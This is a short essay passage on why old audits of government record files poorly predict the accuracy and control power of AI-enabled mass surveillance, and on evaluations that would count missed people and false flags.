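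The old audits could still be a poor guide to future systems. They studied files that clerks assembled from forms, whereas a phone can record its location automatically. Systems have also become far more accurate at some tasks, such as face recognition with London's cameras. And a dictator trying to stay in power may spend much more on identifying people correctly than a welfare agency would.

The audits measured how many entries were complete and correct. They didn't measure how many wanted people the police failed to find or how many citizens changed their behaviour. Even if future files have exactly the same error rates, we can't infer from the audits how much control a government could get from those files.

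Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) proposes tracking the risk that AI is used to collect, analyse or de-anonymise people's data on a mass scale, alongside the risks of cyberattacks and bioweapons. Tests for this purpose could give better measurements of accuracy by counting both missed people and false flags before an agency bought a system. Realistic tests would need to include records that share the same mistake and searches for people who aren't in the data.
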